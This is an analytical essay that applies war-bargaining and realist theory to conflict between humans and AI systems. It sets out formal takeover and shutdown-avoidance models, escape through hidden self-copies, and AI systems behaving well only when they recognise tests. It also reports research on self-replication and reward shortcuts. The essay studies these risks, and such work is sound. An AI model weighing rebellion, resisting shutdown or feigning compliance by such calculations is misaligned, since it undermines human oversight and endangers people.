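Information failures are likely because nobody knows how to turn a score on a test of AI abilities into a chance of winning a war. Humans and AI systems have fought no earlier wars to learn from, and AI systems can behave in surprising ways outside their training conditions. People may also be overconfident. If they think AI systems will always be docile tools, they will put their own chance of victory at 1. With a cost of war of 0.1, they would then refuse any share below 0.9, and an AI system that thought it had an even chance would fight rather than accept at most 0.1.

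Power shifts are likely because AI systems improve with more data and computing power, sometimes in jumps, and may come to improve one another. In the four-period example, AI is A and humanity is B. On Goldstein's account, humanity may attack while it still can, though he notes that the rising side may foresee this and strike first. Some of the most likely subjects of negotiation are also sources of power, as the Finnish islands were. An AI system that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation, as do people who agree to give one up. He sees no obvious compromise over an AI system's right to improve itself, because even a limited right allows a limited shift in power.

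A lack of focal points would make a war between humans and AI systems harder to contain. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without an agreement by stopping at conspicuous lines, or focal points, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein describes the choice between limited and total war as a stag hunt, in which each side holds back only if it expects the other to. Human enemies can spare each other's cities, but AI systems may have no cities or civilians to spare, and their data centres may be in human cities. The lack of focal points explains how a war would spread better than it explains how one would start.

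He matches each cause with remedies. Better tests of AI abilities and more research into how AI systems work internally would reduce disagreement about who would win. Capping the growth of capabilities would keep the shift in power small enough for bargaining to work, as it does in the example when the later chance of winning is 0.8 or less. To create focal points, he suggests giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica, or publishing a list that pairs each human city with a computing cluster. He also suggests giving AI systems property and contract rights, which would make peace more profitable, and a place in democratic institutions.

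The cap is the remedy that fits the model best, but it creates the same commitment problem among AI developers. Each company or government would gain by exceeding the cap while the others kept to it, so somebody would have to enforce it.

Others in the debate about AI risk use the same model to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that rational parties who can communicate will usually trade or compromise because war wastes resources. The model already assumes that each side cares only about its own share, so an AI system's alien values would not add to the danger. Many people would expect genetically enhanced humans to trade with the rest of us even if they became much cleverer, and on this view they should expect the same of AI.

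The argument is right that different values alone don't produce a war. But most peaceful trade between strangers happens where courts enforce contracts. In the four-period example, both sides were rational and would have liked a fair division, but they still didn't get one. Whether trade is the better forecast depends largely on whether anything could hold a strong AI system to a bargain it made while it was weak.

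*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) suggests that advanced AI systems might make credible commitments that people can't, for example by letting others inspect their workings or by handing later decisions to a successor trained to keep the deal. If A could bind itself in this way, B would have no reason to attack. But the agents could also commit to incompatible demands. If one locks in a demand for 50 per cent of a resource and the other locks in 70 per cent, each falls back on whatever it planned to do without a deal, which may be to fight.

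Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems whose power is comparable to ours. He writes that bargaining models do not apply to people who step on ant-hills, because the cost of a conflict to the stronger side shrinks as the gap in power grows. Suppose A would win with probability 0.99 at a cost of only 0.001. A will accept no less than 0.989 of the prize, which leaves at most 0.011 for B. The model still predicts peace, but on terms that could be close to surrender. If the prize were vast, 1 per cent of it might be plenty, but B would depend entirely on A to keep handing it over.

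### Opposed interests from unrelated goals

Goldstein starts from conflicting goals, whereas Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*, examined whether agents with unrelated goals would also have opposed interests. They placed two simulated agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, in a small maze. They trained the human agent on each of many random goals as though it were alone. Then they froze its behaviour and trained the AI agent against it, also on many random goals, to represent a machine that learns much faster than people do.

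The researchers calculated each agent's power for every combination of positions in the maze, adapting Turner and colleagues' measure, which averages over all the goals an agent might have. They then checked whether positions that were good for one agent were also good for the other. A correlation of 1 would mean the two always valued the same situations, and minus 1 that their interests were exactly opposed.

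With unrelated goals, the correlation was −0.54 for agents that gave most weight to the next move and −0.32 for agents that planned far ahead. The human agent tended to do worse wherever the AI agent had more options, although neither had the goal of harming the other and they could pass through each other freely. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

Preventing the agents from sharing a square had different effects depending on how far ahead they looked. For short-sighted agents the correlation rose to −0.45, because both did badly when they stood next to each other and so shared an interest in keeping apart. For far-sighted agents it fell to the same value, because the AI agent could now trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. The AI agent gained most from positions that allowed it to do this, and the advantage appeared quite suddenly as its planning horizon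 lengthened.

The agents' interests aligned more closely when their goals were more similar. When their goals were identical, the correlation between their interests was 1. In a smaller grid of nine squares, that correlation was about −0.5 for unrelated goals, and it reached zero only when the goals themselves had a correlation of about 0.2. A neutral relationship in that grid therefore required some deliberate alignment, though the exact amount depends on how the experimenters blended the two sets of goals.

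The result depends partly on how the experimenters defined goals. Each random goal assigned a value to every combination of the two agents' positions, so the AI agent's position mattered as much to the human agent's goal as the human agent's own position did. An AI agent that moved freely would naturally interfere with such goals. Real agents are indifferent to most of what others do, so their interests may clash less. The human agent also never adapted to the AI agent's presence, and the two could not make a deal. The simulations therefore support the claim that unrelated goals can produce opposed interests, which is the starting point for Fearon's question about bargaining.

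### Language models with and without an enforcer

Researchers have also run experiments of this kind with language models, which can talk, make promises and explain their choices. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) put copies of four models in a repeated game with no authority above the players. In each period a player could attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. He ran 80 games under each set of conditions.

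When two players didn't know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in war, nearly always in the first period. With three players, the figure was 81.3 per cent. When two players knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. When two players could send non-binding public messages, the share of games ending in war fell to 42.5 per cent. The differences between conditions also appeared within individual models, even though some models went to war far more often than others.

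But the prompt told each player that its best outcome was to attack while the other did nothing. Fearon's gunslingers have these preferences, whereas the peaceful states in the stag hunt most prefer mutual restraint. The experiment shows that models often strike first when told to prefer exploiting a trusting opponent, and that communication makes this less common. It is much weaker evidence that harmless agents would fight out of fear. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which language models were also highly sensitive to the framing of the scenario, and behaved more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

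Other simulations include an authority. In *MASS* (2026), simulated agents put about 23 per cent of their society's resources into conflict when they had no government, and under 10 per cent once one had emerged. Realists would expect a drop. But the government emerged during the simulation and was not introduced by the researchers, so lower conflict may have helped it to form, as well as resulting from it. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes a related framework called Artificial Leviathan, in which language-model agents start in a violent state of nature and develop shared rules out of self-interest, much as Hobbes imagined.

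*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and could contribute to a common pool, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. An agent got back only 0.32 of each token it contributed, so selfish agents would give nothing, although all five would be better off if everyone gave everything. In some versions, one agent was a manager who could see what each agent had given and spend a token to take three from a free-rider.

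With no manager and no communication, groups of Claude or GPT-4o agents contributed something in almost every round, Grok agents in 16 per cent of cases and Qwen agents never. With a manager, Grok agents always contributed and Qwen agents contributed in 56 to 76 per cent of cases. Seyedin and colleagues credit the manager, but the agents with a manager could also talk to one another. In a separate experiment with no manager, communication alone raised Grok's rate of contributing from 4.5 to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent, so most of the improvement could have come from communication.

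The better evidence that an enforcer sustains cooperation comes from groups of different models that could talk in every version of the experiment. With an elected manager, nearly all the agents contributed. Removing the manager reduced cooperation by between 9 and 19.5 percentage points in every mixture that included Qwen, and by half a point in the one that didn't. Four Claude agents could keep a single Qwen agent contributing without a manager, but when Qwen and Grok were both present, both drifted towards giving nothing by the last round. The manager mattered most in groups with too many free-riders for the other agents' example to keep them contributing.

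This game is far from war, since agents can't destroy each other and giving a single token counted as cooperation. But it shows some difficulties of creating an authority among AI agents. Qwen agents kept breaking promises even when a manager could punish them. When the manager received a salary, five of the six models offered other agents private favours in exchange for votes. In groups of a single model, no manager lost an election in 27 attempts.

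Agents may also prefer to have no enforcer. *PAVE* (2026) summarises an experiment in which agents could choose whether to join an institution that punished free-riders. GPT-4o agents joined it and cooperated, while models trained for step-by-step reasoning consistently chose the option without enforcement and exploited it.

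## Do the defensive-realist objections carry over?

Defensive realists agree that anarchy frightens states, but they think a frightened state usually does better to stop once it is reasonably safe. They argue that other states resist a state that keeps expanding, that defence is often easier than attack, that peaceful states can prove they are peaceful, and that a state can have enough security. Similar arguments in the debate about AI would explain why a machine might leave people alone even though more power would help it.

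### Resistance to expansion

Waltz expects states to arm or ally against any one of them that grows too strong, so bids for dominance tend to fail. Napoleon and Hitler both ended up fighting coalitions much stronger than their own countries. A prudent government would anticipate such a coalition and stop expanding earlier.

Mearsheimer replies that coalitions form slowly and work badly. A threatened state would rather leave the fighting to someone else, which he calls buck-passing. In the 1930s Britain, France and the Soviet Union each hoped that another would bear the burden of stopping Germany. An aggressor can use the delay to beat its opponents one at a time.

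Both men argued mainly from modern Europe. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) covers other places and periods through eight case studies spanning more than 2,000 years in total. If balancing worked as Waltz describes, systems of states should tend to return to balance after a disturbance. The researchers found no such tendency. Balances sometimes lasted a long time, but in several cases one state came to dominate the rest.

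China before 221 BC is the most striking example because it looked so much like early modern Europe. Seven large states with professional armies and shifting alliances had competed for more than two centuries when one of them, Qin, conquered the other six. Victoria Hui examines the case in *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System*, a chapter of *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, eds., 2007). Qin's rivals did ally against it, but Qin broke up their alliances with bribes and separate deals and built a stronger army and administration. Rome rose differently, with Greek states repeatedly inviting the Romans in to help against nearer enemies and all ending up under Roman rule.

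Wohlforth and colleagues attribute such failures partly to free-riding, since every state benefits when another stops the aggressor. States were also often unsure which neighbour was the most dangerous, and many could not copy an aggressor's reforms in time. How far a conqueror expanded depended heavily on whether it could govern the territory it had taken. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject for *World Politics*, concludes in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* that the stronger versions of the theory cannot survive this evidence. He thinks a weak version might survive, but only if it separates Waltz's account of how anarchy acts on states from his predictions about how systems turn out.

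This history weakens Waltz's prediction more than his advice, because a fairly safe state should still gamble on hegemony only if it is very likely to succeed or to survive failure. The modern bids for hegemony suggested a success rate of one in five. At that rate, a state that was 90 per cent safe at home would need more than an 87.5 per cent chance of surviving a failed bid. If the longer record justified a success rate of one half, it would still need more than 80 per cent.

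An AI system that tried to seize resources would also meet resistance from governments, companies and perhaps other AI systems. As Hendrycks notes, the prospect of retaliation is one reason not to seek power. The causes of past failures to resist could easily recur, though. A company that earns billions from a system would bear only part of the harm if the system turned against everyone, so it has a reason to delay acting. Two rival governments might each hope that the other would act first. People also may not know what an AI system can do until it does it, whereas Qin's neighbours could at least count its soldiers.

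### The odds of success

Even unreliable resistance changes an agent's calculation. In the earlier example, three quarters of random goals favoured waiting, which carried no risk. Now suppose the agent must bid for power to get the wider choice of outcomes. The bid succeeds with probability $q$, and failure is worth 0, the worst possible utility. If the agent refrains, it gets one outcome. If it bids and succeeds, it can choose among $n$ others. The utility of each outcome is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

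If the best of the $n$ outcomes is worth $M$, the agent should bid when $qM$ is more than the value of restraint. That value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls below $qM$ with probability $qM$. The average of $M$, the largest of $n$ such numbers, is $n/(n+1)$. The share of random goals that favour a bid is therefore

$$q \cdot \frac{n}{n+1}$$

With three outcomes the share is $0.75q$, which is three quarters if success is certain, half if $q$ is two thirds, and 15 per cent if $q$ is one fifth. Adding outcomes doesn't raise it much. With 1,000 outcomes the share is just under $q$, and it can never exceed $q$. This is why Tarsney's result, that almost any agent would find near-absolute power attractive, makes an exception for attempts that would sacrifice too much.

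Agents also differ widely around the average. One that gets 0.9 from peace can gain at most 0.1 by winning and could lose 0.9, so it should bid only if $q$ is above 0.9. One that gets 0.1 from peace might bid when $q$ is only slightly above 0.1.

The researcher Carl Shulman made the general point early in the debate. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how an AI system values cooperation compared with successful aggression and with failure. If these are worth $C$, $S$ and $F$ to it, aggression pays only when

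$$q > \frac{C - F}{S - F}$$

A weak system has a small $q$, so it should prefer to cooperate even if it places no value on people. The inequality also explains Shulman's two suggestions for a world that can't build reliably safe systems, which are to build systems with demands that people could satisfy with few resources, and to make credible commitments that narrow the gap between cooperation and successful aggression. With $S$ at 1 and $F$ at 0, raising the value of cooperation from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the required probability of success from 50 to 90 per cent.

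Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, splits the same choice into five parts. Three, which correspond to $C$, $S$ and $F$, are how satisfied the system is with its best alternative to a takeover, how much it would value a successful one, and how much it dislikes failed attempts. The fourth is the system's estimate of its chance of success. The fifth is inhibition, its dislike of things it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. If inhibition lowers the value of success from 1 to 0.8, a system that gets 0.5 from peace needs a 62.5 per cent chance of success instead of 50 per cent.

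Carlsmith adds that the agent has to want what takeover would actually produce. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but if the only way to conquer it is a nuclear attack, they may not want to rule the wasteland that would be left. He thinks classic arguments for AI risk skip over much of this because they imagine a system so powerful that takeover is very easy. Such a system has no reason to fear failure, and it has so many ways to take over that it can probably find one that avoids its inhibitions. If takeover is hard, the inference from "power would be useful" to "the system will try to take over" is much weaker.

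The fourth part is the system's own estimate, which may be wrong. Waltz's reckless states overrate their chances, and he predicts only that they will suffer for it later, by which time they may have harmed their neighbors. Similarly, an overconfident AI system could do great damage in a bid that was always going to fail.

### When a machine would confront people

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, follows a similar choice over time. An AI system earns a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. In each period people may shut it down, with probability $p$. The system can live with this risk, or it can pay a cost $k$ once and escape human control for ever. It counts a reward one period later at $\gamma$ times its present value, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. The two policies are worth

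$$V_{\text{comply}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}, \qquad V_{\text{confront}} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma} - k$$

With $\gamma$ at 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, complying is worth 50.25 and confronting is worth 99 minus any loss from the conflict. The system should confront people if that loss is less than 48.75 periods' worth of reward. A less patient system, with $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, should confront them only if the loss is less than about 3.7. One with $\gamma$ at 0.5 would never confront anyone, even with a 50 per cent risk of shutdown per period, because it discounts future reward too heavily.

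Saklakov also argues that nearly every system whose goals don't rule out harming people would eventually confront them. His own figures don't support this, since the patient system in the example doesn't confront people if the cost is 50. More importantly, he assumes that an attempt always succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the system with nothing, and that there is no other penalty for trying. The patient system should then confront people only if its chance of success is above 50.25/99, or about 51 per cent.

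The off-switch affects the value of both complying and rebelling. If people reduced the risk of shutdown from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent per period, complying would be worth about 91, and the system would need a 92 per cent chance of success for rebelling to be worthwhile. So a system that faces little risk of shutdown has less reason to rebel, as Jervis would expect. But people also need the switch to make a rebellion fail. The best off-switch would certainly stop a rebelling system and would almost never be used on a cooperative one.

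For present systems, low odds of success seem to be the main reason the risk is low. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines a claim by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. The three researchers work at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a rise in risk.

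Their review was light and relied only on the company's internal report. But if they are right, present safety depends on $q$, the part of the calculation that developers are working hardest to increase. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. Automated research could shorten the time in which limited capabilities offer protection.

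The balancing objection therefore carries over to AI systems that can expect to lose a conflict. But it gives no reason to think they will always expect to lose, and a system that expects to grow stronger may cooperate now and reconsider later. Saklakov leaves this out because he treats the system's chance of success as constant. When a state waits, its rivals usually have time to grow too, but an AI system that improves quickly may gain far more from waiting than the people around it do.

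### Attack and defence

Defensive realists also argue that conquest is harder than it looks. Jervis held that the security dilemma is mild when defence has the advantage, because a state can then make itself much safer without making its neighbours much less safe. It is milder still if defences, such as forts, look different from weapons for attack. Stephen Van Evera, in *Causes of War* (1999), argued that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and that governments often think it is easy when it isn't. In 1914 Europe's general staffs planned for quick offensives, but machine guns and barbed wire gave defenders the advantage.

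Mearsheimer doubts that anyone can measure this offence-defence balance. Tanks can hold ground as well as take it, so a neighbour learns little from counting them. He also points out that attackers often win, citing in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* a count of 63 wars between 1815 and 1980, in which the state that started the war won 39, about 60 per cent. But states mostly start wars they expect to win, often against much weaker opponents, so this figure overstates the odds for a great power attacking several others. Mearsheimer himself gives the defence a large advantage at sea.

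Among AI systems, either offense or defense could have the advantage. An attacker on a computer network needs only one flaw, while the defender has to guard against all of them. But defenders can prepare in advance. Carlsmith points out that when the first superintelligent system arrives, many somewhat weaker AI systems will already exist, and people will probably have used them to strengthen computer security and test the arrangements for monitoring their successors.

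The advantage of defence also helps an AI system that is trying to survive. If it can hide copies of itself on machines around the world, people may be unable to remove it after a failed bid, which makes failure less bad for the system. Suppose the system values cooperation at 0.5 and success at 1. If it values failure at 0, it needs more than a 50% chance of success to prefer a bid to cooperation. If hidden copies raise the value of failure to 0.25, that threshold falls to one in three.

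*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race between AI developers as a case in which attack has every advantage. It compares the race with a nuclear standoff. Let $V$ be the value of winning, $\pi$ the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and $I$ an upfront cost. Striking first pays only if

$$V > \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}$$

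If $I$ is 10 and $D$ is 1,000, a strike with even odds needs a prize worth more than 1,020, and one with a 10 per cent chance needs a prize worth more than 9,100. Retaliation makes a first strike a very bad bet. According to the paper, nobody can retaliate in the AI race. The first developer to build an AI system with general human abilities and keep control of it gains complete dominance over the others. If it loses control, the others suffer the disaster too, so holding back does not protect them.

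The conclusion follows if dominance is complete. Carlsmith is less sure that it would be, since large numbers of fast AI systems only a little better than people might successfully resist a single superior one. The leading developer's rivals would presumably also have similar technology. If those rivals could still do serious harm, deterrence would return.

The argument is also harder to apply to agents that want resources. Among states, a defensive advantage protects what others already hold. But much of what Bostrom's agent wants, such as the ore in asteroids, belongs to nobody. A defensive advantage makes it more urgent to get there first, because whoever arrives first can then keep it. It therefore does more to protect people's existing property than to stop an AI system from growing.

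### Showing restraint

Glaser, in *Realists as Optimists* (1994), and Kydd, in *Sheep in Sheep's Clothing* (1997), argued that states seeking only security can show it by doing something a greedy state would be unwilling to do. Suppose a peaceful state loses 1 unit of value by giving up its tanks, while a would-be conqueror loses 5 because it was planning to use them. If the trust that follows is worth 3, only the peaceful state will give them up. Mearsheimer replies that such a signal shows only present intentions, and a new government may have different ones.

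An AI system would find it harder than a peaceful state to show that it is peaceful, because a hostile system could easily send most of the same signals. A system planning to take over later can behave well in every test with almost no harm to its plan, as long as it knows that it is being tested. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic lists among the limitations of its case that its models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A convincing signal would have to hinder a hostile system more than a friendly one, such as giving up its ability to copy itself, or letting people read its plans directly, if anyone learns to do that. Inspectors can't read a state's intentions directly, so in this respect an AI system could eventually do better than any government.

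The lack of such proof is dangerous by itself. In Saklakov's model, people who think a system would gain from confronting them have reason to shut it down first, and a system that expects this has nothing to gain by cooperating. He also warns that checking a system's incentives could be computationally intractable, because it requires solving the planning problem the system faces. The results he relies on concern the hardest cases, and he grants that real problems often have structure that makes them easier. For now, the objection doesn't carry over well.

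### Whether the wish for power runs out

Defensive realists think security has diminishing returns. A state that is 99 per cent safe can gain at most one percentage point of safety from another army, and it may lose more than that by alarming its neighbours. Mearsheimer replies that a state never knows how much power is enough, but even his great powers want power for a purpose that enough of it would fulfil.

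An AI system's goal may not be of this kind, as with Bostrom's system that keeps rechecking its paperclips, but whether it should attempt a takeover still depends on its odds of success. Suppose the system wants just one paperclip and is 99.99 per cent sure that it has made one. Taking over the world could at best make it completely sure. If it would lose the paperclip by failing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99.99 per cent. Carlsmith thinks the silliness of this example shows that Bostrom imagines takeover as having almost no downside.

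By contrast, a system might value every additional paperclip equally and be able to make a billion times as many after taking over as under human rule. It would then expect more paperclips from attempting a takeover whenever the chance of success was above one in a billion. No plausible amount of balancing would lower the odds that far, and failure can't be worse for the system than having no paperclips. Its only remaining reason to wait would be that a later attempt might have better odds.

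The difference between these two systems matters more than any reasonable difference in the strength of their opponents. It also explains why Shulman recommends demands that people can satisfy with few resources. People could give the first system nearly everything it wants and hardly notice the loss. To satisfy the second, they would have to give up a share of all resources at least as large as its chance of taking them by force.

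Real systems will probably have several aims, and Carlsmith thinks this may help. He imagines someone who cares about spending the next week with their family and about making a single paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip more certain but would mean a month away from home, so they stay. That works because both aims are limited. A small unlimited aim can outweigh large limited ones when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a system gets 0.9 from its limited aims under peace and would get 1 after a takeover, but also values each paperclip at a millionth of a unit. If a takeover would bring it a billion paperclips, they would be worth 1,000. The system should then attempt the takeover if its chance of success is above about one in 1,100, even though paperclips hardly matter to it in daily life.

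Carlsmith doubts there is much commercial reason to build systems that care about the indefinite future. Most useful tasks are short, and even "help this company grow over the next five years" has an end. But developers might produce unlimited aims by accident. For example, a system trained to be harmless might interpret this as minimising harm for all time.

Limited goals are also not enough by themselves to prevent conflict. Saklakov's system earns a reward of 1 in each period whatever it owns, so it has no use for extra resources. It confronts people anyway, because they might switch it off. If the risk of shutdown were zero, complying would be worth 100 and confronting 99 at most, so the system would have no reason to confront anyone. Like a defensive realist's state, it is content with what it has as long as it can be sure of keeping it. The objection therefore carries over in full to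 systems that have limited goals and no reason to fear for them, but it fails for a system with an unlimited goal, even if nobody threatens it.

### When nobody can resist

All four objections assume that someone is left to resist, defend themselves or be reassured, but a singleton faces nobody like that. Its chance of success is close to 1, so the share of random goals that favour a bid goes back up to $n/(n+1)$, which is 99.9 per cent when success opens 1,000 outcomes. Even the system that gets 0.9 from peace would take over, as long as winning offered it anything better and it had no strong objection to the method. Carlsmith notes that this case requires very little instrumental convergence. The system only has to value ruling slightly more than its best alternative.

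Even if a system takes power, it is still unclear how it would treat the people under it. Thompson examines this in stages, each worse for humanity than the last. His system wants zinc, which people own, and it gives no weight to human welfare. At first, people can still punish theft. If they would be better off punishing theft than tolerating it, their threat is credible and the system buys its zinc.

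Next he removes the threat, and then the rival systems to which people could flee. In both cases the system has a reason to hold back, as noted earlier, but only if it is patient enough. A system without rivals can seize everything once or tax people for ever. If $S$ is its gain from seizing everything, $s$ its gain in each later period, $T$ its gain from taxing and $\delta$ the weight it puts on the next period, taxing is better when

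$$\delta(S - s) \ge S - T$$

If seizing yields 10 once and 1 in each later period, while taxing yields 6 in every period, the system taxes when its discount factor $\delta$ is at least 4/9, or about 0.44. Thompson calls a ruler who makes this choice a "rational autocrat".

Finally, he gives the system only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves nothing worth stealing. If the system wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance. If trading is worth 5 to it and ignoring people is worth 2, it will pay as long as it values later zinc at least 40 per cent as much as zinc now. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people have no credible sanctions, they have nowhere to flee, and the system is short-sighted.

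He therefore warns that building short-sighted AI systems for the sake of safety could backfire. In Saklakov's model, by contrast, the short-sighted system never confronts anyone. The two results are compatible because one concerns the time after a takeover and the other the time before it. A short-sighted system has little reason to go to the trouble of seizing control, but if it already has control, it has little reason to leave anything for later.

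This safeguard works only while the system has a use for people. Thompson argues that the system would still want their zinc, because its time is better spent on other things, such as engineering in space. But the example could include another option, in which the system seizes everything now for a gain of 10, spends 22 on machines to replace the people, and collects 8 in every later period. It would prefer this to taxing if $\delta$ is above 0.9, so a moderately patient system would keep people alive but a very patient one would replace them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be very patient, because software doesn't age.

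The figures are invented, and if machines cost more, the ruler would keep taxing. But people under such a ruler would depend on those prices staying favourable and could do nothing to influence them, so it is important to avoid that situation. Carlsmith thinks that people might well prevent any single system from gaining such an advantage. He hopes to do this with the help of other powerful AI systems, but recognises that those systems might cooperate against people, or that each might stop following instructions and act independently.

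## Where states and AI systems differ

In hoping that AI systems could keep one another in check, Carlsmith treats them as units much like states, but the comparison fits poorly in some ways. Unlike a state, a language model runs on computers owned by a company that can retrain it next month, and thousands of copies of it may be at work today. Some of these differences make conflict less likely, while others make it more likely or change who would be fighting.

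### Enforcement

States already operate under anarchy, but most AI systems don't, because they run on machines that someone owns, in countries with police and courts. Hendrycks describes the computing power they need as physical, excludable and quantifiable, so an owner can deny access to it and a government can measure it. If one firm's system sabotages another's, the injured firm can sue, so neither system has to rely on force for its security.

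The law protects an AI system only as property, however. A working government restrains and protects its citizens. It also restrains AI systems, and it will prosecute a hacker who wrecks one, but it does nothing if the owner deletes it. For now, AI systems have little of the realist's reason to fear one another, because a government stands over them all. The chess robot's conflict with the roboticist remains, because the law lets her switch the robot off. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) imagines that governments might one day grant AI systems a right not to be switched off, perhaps because some of them had learned to appeal to human compassion. Such a right would protect them, but it would also take away one of people's main ways of restraining them.

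Anarchy could come about if AI systems got beyond the reach of the law. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels say they think this is closer than it sounds. They point to experiments from 2025 and 2026 in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting and exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. But making a copy is probably easier than keeping it running, because the copy has to keep finding machines, by stealing or renting them, faster than people can remove it.

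Enforcement could also weaken even if the laws did not change. In the scenario Hendrycks describes, companies check an AI system's work carefully at first and stop checking after months without a mistake. They then give it vaguer tasks, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Some systems become so entangled in power grids and financial networks that switching them off is very expensive. Suppose that shutting down a system that runs the grid would cost a country 1 billion dollars, and officials see a 5 per cent chance that the system will do 10 billion dollars of harm. The expected harm is 500 million dollars, half the cost of the shutdown, so they leave it running.

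Military use is probably the shortest route to anarchy among AI systems. It requires neither an escape nor a decay of oversight, because the states these systems serve already have no common authority above them. *AI Neorealism*, an essay on threats from AI, describes a security dilemma between such systems. If new weapons favour attack, and the AI systems running them can't make credible commitments to each other, each side's best strategy may include risky pre-emptive strikes and escalating retaliation. The essay treats this as one way in which several AI systems could cause a catastrophe that no single one of them would.

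### Designed goals

Nobody designs what a state wants. Outsiders occasionally try to change a state's goals, as the United States did in Afghanistan and Iraq, but that takes an invasion and may not work. Developers choose what to train an AI system to do and can retrain it if they dislike the result. This is the most hopeful difference, because a developer who had reliably set an agent's goal would not need instrumental convergence to predict its behaviour.

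The usual reply is that shaping a model's behaviour through training is different from shaping its goals. In a common method, developers collect pairs of answers, have people or other models pick the better one, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred ones. Hendrycks notes that such methods mostly leave the model's underlying knowledge and capabilities unchanged. Developers who see only the answers also can't distinguish a model that aims to help from one that has another aim and gives helpful answers because they earn approval.

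Müller and colleagues make a similar point about testing. Testers judge complex systems by what they do, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to find. If a system fails disastrously once in every 100,000 tasks, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing that failure. At ten million customer tasks a day, the system would fail this way about 100 times a day.

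Recent experiments suggest that training has large effects that developers don't fully control. Presumably no developer wanted its model to take forbidden shortcuts in the office tests, but some developers were much better than others at preventing this. The OLMo tests are more striking, because the model's instrumental behaviour rose and then fell sharply while its developers were rewarding only correct answers. The fall was reassuring but seems to have been a side effect.

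The philosopher Maarten Boudry is less worried. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that when language models appear to deceive or blackmail people, they are mostly continuing a story. A model placed in a scenario about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, much as it will write declarations of love in a romance. He adds that laboratories respond to such behaviour by retraining their models, and that newer models score better on alignment tests.

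The first point is fair about conversations, but it matters less once a model has tools, because a company's files are deleted even if the model deleted them only because the story seemed to call for it. Better test scores are encouraging, but a model that had only become better at recognising tests would also score higher. Training therefore weakens the prediction for AI, but nobody can yet measure by how much.

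The power to revise an AI system's goals also has a drawback. *AI Neorealism* mentions that corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it, could prevent AI systems from making credible commitments to each other. Suppose two countries' military systems agree not to attack. Either government could retrain its system that night, so the agreement is no more reliable than the governments' own word. A friendly state can change its plans too, but a new government usually takes years to arrive.

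Bostrom suggests how agents that can change their own goals could commit credibly to their promises. An agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. This would work only if nobody, including its developers, could later change the goal back. Being able to change an AI system's goals may therefore make the system safer for its owner but harder for the owner's rivals to trust.

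### Selection by conquest and by customers

Waltz relies on competition to discipline states that neglect their security, and the harshest discipline is death. In *State Death*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal examines how often states die, covering two centuries of invasion and occupation from eighteenth-century Poland to Iraq. Violent state death almost stopped after 1945. In earlier statistical work, she also found only a weak relationship between a state's power and its survival. Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were the most likely to die.

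Both findings are a problem for a theory of selection, which works only if units disappear fairly often and the ones that disappear lack the trait in question. A buffer state can be as prudent as any other and still disappear because of who its neighbours are.

Fazal attributes the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States promoted after the war. But *The Norm Against Conquest and the Survival of States* (2025), which looks only at the developing world, finds that state death became less likely there for "territorial contenders" and not for sovereign states. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts the occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, even though their borders stayed the same, and describes Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the gravest test of the norm since the Second World War. Conquest still happens, but too rarely to eliminate imprudent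 states, which leaves Waltz with the weaker claim that they lose rank.

Hendrycks applies natural selection to AI, using three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three, since developers build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy what sells. He argues that systems with weaker ethical constraints will spread faster. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second agent will do better whenever breaking the law gives an advantage.

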